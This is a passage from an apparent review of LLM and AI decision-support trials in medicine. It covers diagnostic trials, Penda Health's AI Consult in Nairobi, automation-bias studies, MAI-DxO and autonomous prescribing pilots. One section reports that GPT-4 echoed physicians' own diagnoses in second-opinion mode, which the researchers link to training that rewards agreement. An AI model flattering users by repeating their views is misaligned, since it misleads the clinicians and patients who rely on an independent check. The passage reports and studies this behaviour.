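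The scoring may also account for part of the gap. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for the three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, and only two were for the final diagnosis. GPT-4's score of 92% is therefore not the share of diagnoses it got right. Answers could also gain points by being complete, and a program can easily list every relevant finding, while a physician with six cases and one hour may leave some out.

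GPT-4 also started from a finished case summary. Physicians had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to include in the summary, the work Miller thought made doctors indispensable. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

### Changing how doctors and models work together

Some of the same researchers then reused the cases and scoring but changed how physicians used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a customised version of GPT-4 and tested it with 70 physicians. A member of the team first showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case, so the model always had all the facts.

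One group of physicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise both. Everett and colleagues cite critiquing programs from 1983 as forerunners of this design.

| Group | Average score |
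|---|---|
| Physicians before they saw the model's opinion | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then revised | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both ways of working beat the usual resources, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The physicians who saw the model's opinion first did about 9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

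The trial had no separate group without the model. The 75% is the score of the second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again, as in Friedman's trial of QMR and Iliad. A second look can't explain the 85%, because the physicians who scored it worked through each case once. Everett's participants were also more used to such tools than Goh's, with 39% using generative AI every week, compared with 16% a year earlier. Together, the two trials suggest that how physicians work with the model matters, but they can't separate the effect of the new design from that of the demonstration and the extra practice.

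Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is more than four gains for every loss, compared with two for QMR and Iliad.

In the second-opinion design, the physician's answers seemed to sway the model, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to finish its own analysis before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time. The researchers connect this with a common way of training LLMs, which rewards answers that people like and so encourages agreement. A physician who wants a check on a doubtful diagnosis may just have it repeated back. QMR's critique function did not have this problem, because it compared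 a doctor's guess with a disease profile that the guess could not alter.

The model also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same case, and in 10% of the second-opinion cases it left out the comparison it was supposed to make.

Other trials varied the task or the training. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested decisions about what to do for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment or order another scan. Its 92 physicians worked on five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave physicians 20 hours of teaching on AI before a diagnostic test much like Goh's. Physicians with the model averaged 71% and those without it 43%, by far the largest gain in any of these trials. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial could not show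 how much of the gain depended on it.

In nearly all these experiments the physician read a finished text. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested something a little closer to practice, software that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. The study also found signs that physicians relied on the advice too much.

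### The average gain

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians. An update covers 42 studies published up to June 2026, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (September 2026).

To combine studies that scored diagnoses differently, the researchers divided each difference between physicians with and without an LLM by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure called Hedges' g. The average was 0.20 in the first version and 0.22 in the update (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). A gain of 0.22 would lift an average physician to about the 59th percentile of physicians working without the model. Goh's two percentage points come to about 0.12 on this scale, if the scores were as spread out as Goh's team assumed when planning the trial. That trial therefore looks more like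 a small study of a small effect than an exception.

The gains in Friedman's trial, 0.20 for Iliad and 0.45 for QMR, were no smaller. But his participants had no help before they consulted the program, whereas physicians in both groups of the LLM trials could usually search the web.

The benefit varied considerably between medical fields and between models, and most of the studies used written or simulated cases. The average also combines models of very different ages, so it is a poor guide to what a physician would gain from a current one.

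### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, also reported in September 2026, shows another way advice can fail to improve accuracy. Kremer and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based program that European regulators cleared for medical use in March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each tried to diagnose three rare inflammatory diseases from published case reports. One case was a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears.

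All the physicians first answered unaided. Half then consulted Prof. Valmed, and the other half used conventional resources. The table combines MedPage Today's figures with the unaided scores in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians with usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, unaided | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
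| First choice correct, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among three choices | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

Both groups improved by about the same amount. The difference in the third row favours the software but could easily be due to chance. The clear result is the time, which fell by more than half.

Physicians in Goh's trial did not benefit from a program that was much more accurate than they were. Here the program was no more accurate than a physician with a search engine, so even users who always accepted its first choice would not have been more accurate. The trial used only three cases, and different ones might have given a different result. Reaching the same accuracy in half the time is still useful in a busy clinic, provided the physician knows how far to trust the result.

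Physicians in both groups were overconfident. Before consulting Prof. Valmed, physicians were on average 39% confident in their diagnoses and right 22% of the time. Afterward, they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so their confidence rose by more percentage points than their accuracy. The control group showed the same pattern, which suggests that finding any plausible answer can make a physician too sure.

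### AI Consult in Nairobi

The fullest test of an LLM adviser with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and treats conditions from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its program after two earlier ones. In 2019 Penda added decision trees for common conditions to its electronic record. The trees and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the trees covered only a small part of what clinicians saw. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM that clinicians could consult by pressing a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on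 correct advice.

The version that followed in January 2025, AI Consult, needs no button. It works as follows:

1. The clinician types in one part of the record, such as the symptoms, the examination, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on to the next.
2. The software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Instructions go with it, including a summary of the relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of serious and minor problems.
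3. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action, usually within three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick, and the clinician carries on. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it as it is. After a change, the software checks the record again.

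In one example, a clinician prescribed an antibiotic that the patient did not need. A red alert gave the reason, and the clinician removed the antibiotic.

AI Consult is similar to QMR's critique of a doctor's diagnosis. In both, the clinician forms the plan, and the program compares it with the findings and points out what doesn't fit or is missing. But QMR criticised a diagnosis only when a doctor entered the case and asked it to, while AI Consult reads notes that the clinician has to write anyway, and it also comments on tests and treatment. It therefore reaches clinicians who feel no doubt and so never opened Isabel.

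It also has to deal with the problems of automatic alerts. In early tests, a red window appeared whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how Penda's clinicians worked, so the designers relaxed the standard. They kept the red alerts for missing vital signs, because a diagnosis without a temperature or pulse is unsafe.

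Getting the timing of the advice right took several attempts. At first the program checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models with better reasoning so that advice would arrive before the clinician made a decision.

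### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 of them, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult, and judged whether each contained a significant error. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

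The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool would prevent one treatment error for every 14 visits, which is a substantial effect for an alert, but the panel would still find a treatment error in about half of all visits. The panel's judgements were also uncertain, since two physicians who read the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

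In the opening weeks, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool individually, chose a respected clinician at each site to promote it, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

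The share of those clinicians' visits that set off a red alert on the first check also fell, from 45% at the start to 35% at the end. They seem to have learned which mistakes the program would flag, much as de Dombal's surgeons may have learned from earlier cases.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. Some clinicians complained that the program recommended drugs they could not get, or changed its advice halfway through a visit. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient vomited everything.

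Two patients whose records had triggered red alerts died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access, so the alerts stayed hidden. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. AI Consult recommended oxygen, but this was in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so the clinician may never have seen the recommendation. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the program's advice had caused harm.

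The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians used AI Consult said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and their answers also reflected what they had hoped to get from the visit. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate drugs.

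OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. More fundamentally, the panel judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, its users' notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Some of the apparent errors it prevented may have been questions that a clinician had asked but not written down.

### A randomised trial with 9,691 patients

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial to measure patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

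The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

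| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

In the raw data, the odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with AI Consult as without it. But the trial's main analysis gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which means lower odds of failure with the tool.

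The two figures differ because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with AI Consult but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI Consult patients and 13% of the others. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic.

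| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 failures in 600 (3.0%) | 12 failures in 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 7 failures in 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 21 failures in 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 failures in 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic with more failures. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in the Penda trial avoids it by accounting for the clinic and for differences between individual clinicians.

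The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of AI Consult's effect, though it is still uncertain because the interval includes no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method used for them pulls each clinic's result towards the average. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

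The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by only 13%, as treatment errors had in the earlier study, they would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care would prevent few failures. A trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

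The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult and could have kept habits they learned from it.

### Better notes and half-followed alerts

The results for process measures were clearer. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the notes or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But clinicians could copy the program's suggestions into the record, so a better-written plan does not prove that the patient received better care.

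Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the particular decisions they examined. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, avoid needless malaria drugs, diagnose high blood pressure or spot malnourished children, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. But antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient in the AI Consult group, a saving of about four times the 4 cents that the model cost to run.

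One reason for the limited effect may be that clinicians often did not follow the alerts' advice. The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it in part | 57.3% |
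| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians to act on red alerts. During the trial, Penda added no incentives, and clinicians could ignore the advice, as they could in most hospitals that bought such a program.

The family physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases, so they must have faulted many of those who followed the advice in part, as well as those who ignored it. They were harsher than the reviewers in Nanji's study of medication alerts, who thought just over half of the overrides were appropriate. But the family physicians had only the written record, while the clinical officer had seen the patient and knew whether the recommended drug was in stock or the patient could afford the test.

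## Human checking and the return of autonomous systems, 2018–2026

Clinical officers in Nairobi often did not use good advice. An advisory system also depends on clinicians rejecting wrong advice. This is hard to study in ordinary practice because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so researchers deliberately add errors to the advice.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to judge a model's output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. A randomly chosen half received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the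 other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Reading the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

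After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 percentage points, too large to put down to chance.

The averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its physicians chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. In the override rule, c (the share of the model's errors that physicians corrected) is then about 62%, and h (the share of cases with correct advice that they got wrong) is about 10%. At those rates, a physician's check raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about 87% of the time. This is a rough figure from a few written cases, but it suggests that a model could realistically be accurate enough for checking to stop helping.

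The trial had no group without advice, so it could not show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have alone. There were also errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would see with a good model. That could make the result look worse than it would be in practice. It could also make it look better, because people become suspicious when they keep finding mistakes and stop looking when they rarely find any. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that, because every participant had taken the course, the trial showed that training did not prevent the problem but did not show that training is useless.

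Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong advice from a computer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The product was fictitious and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual.

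People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that the review covers, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Unlike a mistaken colleague, however, one program can give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics.

A program can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers tested only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors. But the result is relevant to alerts like Penda's, in which a green tick may discourage a clinician from looking further.

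Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any outsider had tested it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors would have noticed the false alarms, but because they saw one patient at a time, they could not have known how many cases the program had missed.

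*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026, tested a way to help physicians decide when to doubt a model's advice. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians read six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other LLMs therefore did much of the checking, and their ratings showed physicians where to look. This would help less with errors that all the models share, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones.

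### When the pair does worse than the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, covers many fields, including medicine. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, the scale used earlier for the LLM trials.

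| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Friedman's inequality held comfortably on average, since people did better with AI than without it. But the pair usually did worse than whichever partner was better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In another, the pair did better than either partner, sorting pictures of birds with 90% accuracy, compared with 81% for people and 73% for the AI. People who are good at a task seem to be better at knowing when to trust the machine. In the invented example of programs A and B, the doctor's overrides likewise improved the weaker program's results and made the stronger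 one's worse.

Results varied enormously around the average, which is a doubtful guide to a hospital today because few of the experiments involved doctors with patients and nearly all used systems older than current LLMs. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair because it uses the better of the two partners' solo scores, which was probably helped by some luck. Accuracy also does not measure how serious the errors were.

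Most of the experiments tested one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Only a handful divided the work in advance. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, did something close to that. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the AI first scored each one for risk, and most went to a single radiologist while the riskiest went to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among 105,934 women, this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), which suggests that the single readers did not miss more cancers. The trial covered one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

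### Whether the checkers lose their skill

A clinician who is meant to catch a machine's mistakes must still be able to do the task without it. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

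In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often in unaided examinations after the centres adopted such software in routine practice. In the three months before adoption, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

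The study compared two periods and had no control group. Patients examined without the software in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones, although the fall remained after adjustment for recorded differences. Doctors may also have been busier, or may have taken less care over examinations without the software because these felt old-fashioned. None of these explanations would involve a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient.

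A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After removal |
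|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed, but the less experienced doctors did not keep a clear benefit. Most of the apparent gain in the last column disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because three doctors with low detection rates did very few in the final phase.

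Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be a habit that fades once doctors stop using the software. That would help a hospital that switches the system off permanently, but not one whose system fails unexpectedly. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it. The trial was too small to settle the matter, since its interval for the experienced group would allow a fall from 28% to about 23%.

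### MAI-DxO and the hard published cases

Human checking becomes harder to defend when the machine is much better than the person checking it. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a paper from Microsoft on the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), an LLM-based system that works through a case by choosing its own questions and tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design in detail.

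The test used 304 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same kind of case that the Pittsburgh group had used. Goh's physicians had started from a complete summary, but here the system had to gather the facts:

1. It receives two or three sentences about the patient, such as a woman of 29 with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils that antibiotics have not helped.
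2. One LLM plays five parts. The first ranks the three likeliest diseases and gives each a probability. The second picks up to three tests that would best separate them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent.
3. After this debate the system asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
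4. A second LLM, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case. It reveals only what a doctor would learn from that question or test.
5. The system revises its probabilities and repeats the process until it is confident enough to stop.

Nori and colleagues place their work in a tradition that includes Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program. People had to enter the probabilities and costs into that program. In Nori and colleagues' system, the LLM supplies the probabilities from its training, and another program looks up American prices.

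One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the five roles, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, which ran on the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser first. The answer was yes, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

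| 2025 version | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a spending limit, the five roles raised o3's accuracy by about one percentage point and cut costs by more than two-thirds. Most of the diagnostic ability was therefore already in the model. The roles raised accuracy more in weaker models.

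The physicians scored only 20% overall, and the best reached 41%, but all 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or the web, in case they found the published answers. They answered only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores in the table cover all 304, though the models did slightly better on the newest cases than on the full set.

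The *Science* version partly addressed this objection. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, gives 22% for generalists without reference material and 36% for those who could use textbooks and search the internet, so access to references explains less than half of the gap. On a separate set of cases from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This gap is still large but smaller, as one would expect when the cases were not chosen for their difficulty.

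Park also relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had accepted the point in 2025 and asked whether the fair comparison was with one doctor or a whole hospital. The answer depends on where the patient is treated, since a teaching hospital can provide a team but a remote clinic may have only a generalist.

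The test would have other limits even with specialists as opponents. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test could not show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The cost estimates did not include pain, danger or waiting. When the system ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers objected to only eight, but an invented result can't surprise anyone the way a real one can. The gatekeeper's answers were also accurate and in clinical language, so MAI-DxO never had to examine a patient or judge whether one was telling the truth, which Miller considered central to diagnosis.

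Microsoft did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A study with real patients is planned at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

OpenAI's o1 also outperformed physicians on several kinds of task, including cases from a real emergency department, according to another 2026 *Science* paper summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). By contrast, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found that models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. According to M3 Global Research, they concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously. MAI-DxO's third role is meant to correct premature commitment to a diagnosis, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

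### A camera that decides who sees a specialist

The systems that already act without a clinician are built to do far less than MAI-DxO. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff, an eye specialist in Iowa, developed IDx-DR through his company to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

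A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes and sends the pictures to the program. The program either detects more than mild retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, the program flags this and the operator retakes them.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR in 2018 with 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. The operators had no experience of photographing eyes and got four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre used those to establish who had the disease. The researchers had set the pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease who get a negative result. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2% and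 its specificity was 90.7%. It produced a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes could be judged.

If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, at those rates the program would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people who don't have it, so about half of the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral sends the patient to a specialist, who corrects the mistake. A missed case is worse, because no clinician looks at the picture and the patient goes home falsely reassured for a year.

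Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. Many people with diabetes never go for their yearly eye examination. In a 2024 trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues offered half of them an autonomous eye test during a routine diabetes visit and referred the other half to an eye specialist in the usual way. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been screened, compared with 22% of the second. At those screening rates, a program that misses 13% of cases will find far more disease than a specialist who misses none. The trial measured how many people completed an examination, but not whether the screening protected their sight.

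Abràmoff founded the company that paid for the 2018 trial. The independent reading centre and the pass marks set in advance limit how much this could have affected the result.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has gone further than screening. A 2024 state law created an office for AI policy that can suspend particular state rules for a company while it tries out a product under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose program renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers nearly 200 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The program asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the program works alone.

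Renewing a prescription is often clerical work, but a dose that suited a patient last year may be dangerous if her kidneys have since deteriorated. Doctors in Nanji's study handled warnings about this kind of problem worst. A program that relies on the patient's answers will miss the problem if she does not know about the deterioration.

In October 2026 Utah approved a second pilot, in which a program from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The company says the pilot is the first of its kind in the United States, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The program can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

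The system is thus advisory for the first 100 patients and autonomous after that. The stages make sense because the state learns something before it gives up control, but the numbers are small for finding rare errors. If a physician approved 100 prescriptions and found no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would not appear in the first 500 about 61% of the time. These figures assume that physicians notice every mistake, but after approving a long run of sensible prescriptions, they are in the same position as Dratsch's radiologists after the first ten mammograms.

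For a skin cream, that may be enough. The same scheme would be much too weak for a drug that can kill.

### What the narrow tasks have in common

| System | What it receives | What it can decide | When a clinician takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Photographs of the retinas of a person with diabetes | Refer, or test again in a year | After a referral |
| Doctronic | An existing prescription and the patient's answers | Renew, or pass to a doctor | First 250 renewals in each drug class, and any case passed on |
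| Nolla Health | Information about a patient with acne | A treatment from a short list | Every case at first, later a sample |

Before any of these programs starts, someone has already settled the hardest question by establishing that the patient has diabetes, has acne, or takes a known drug. None of the programs has to work out, as INTERNIST-1 did, which of 500 diseases might be present and which findings belong together.

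The list of permitted answers is short, which lets the builders test each one and limits the harm a bad answer can do. IDx-DR and Doctronic can both handle uncertain cases safely by passing the patient to a human. Clinicians remain involved by deciding in advance what the program may do and reviewing groups of results afterwards. This is closer to how a hospital supervises its laboratory than to how users consulted QMR.

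The alternative is also often no care, or care after a long wait, which helps explain why these tasks came first. They can still be unsafe, because the program may lack a decisive fact even when the task is narrow. For example, doctors avoid some acne treatments in pregnancy, so a program that can prescribe one of them has to ask whether the patient is pregnant, and the patient has to know.

### Where US law draws the line

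The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some advisory software in the 21st Century Cures Act. A program falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic instruments, or patterns in such signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
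- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition puts the standard view into law. The software is exempt from regulation because a clinician, who can see the reasons for its recommendations, decides how to treat the patient.

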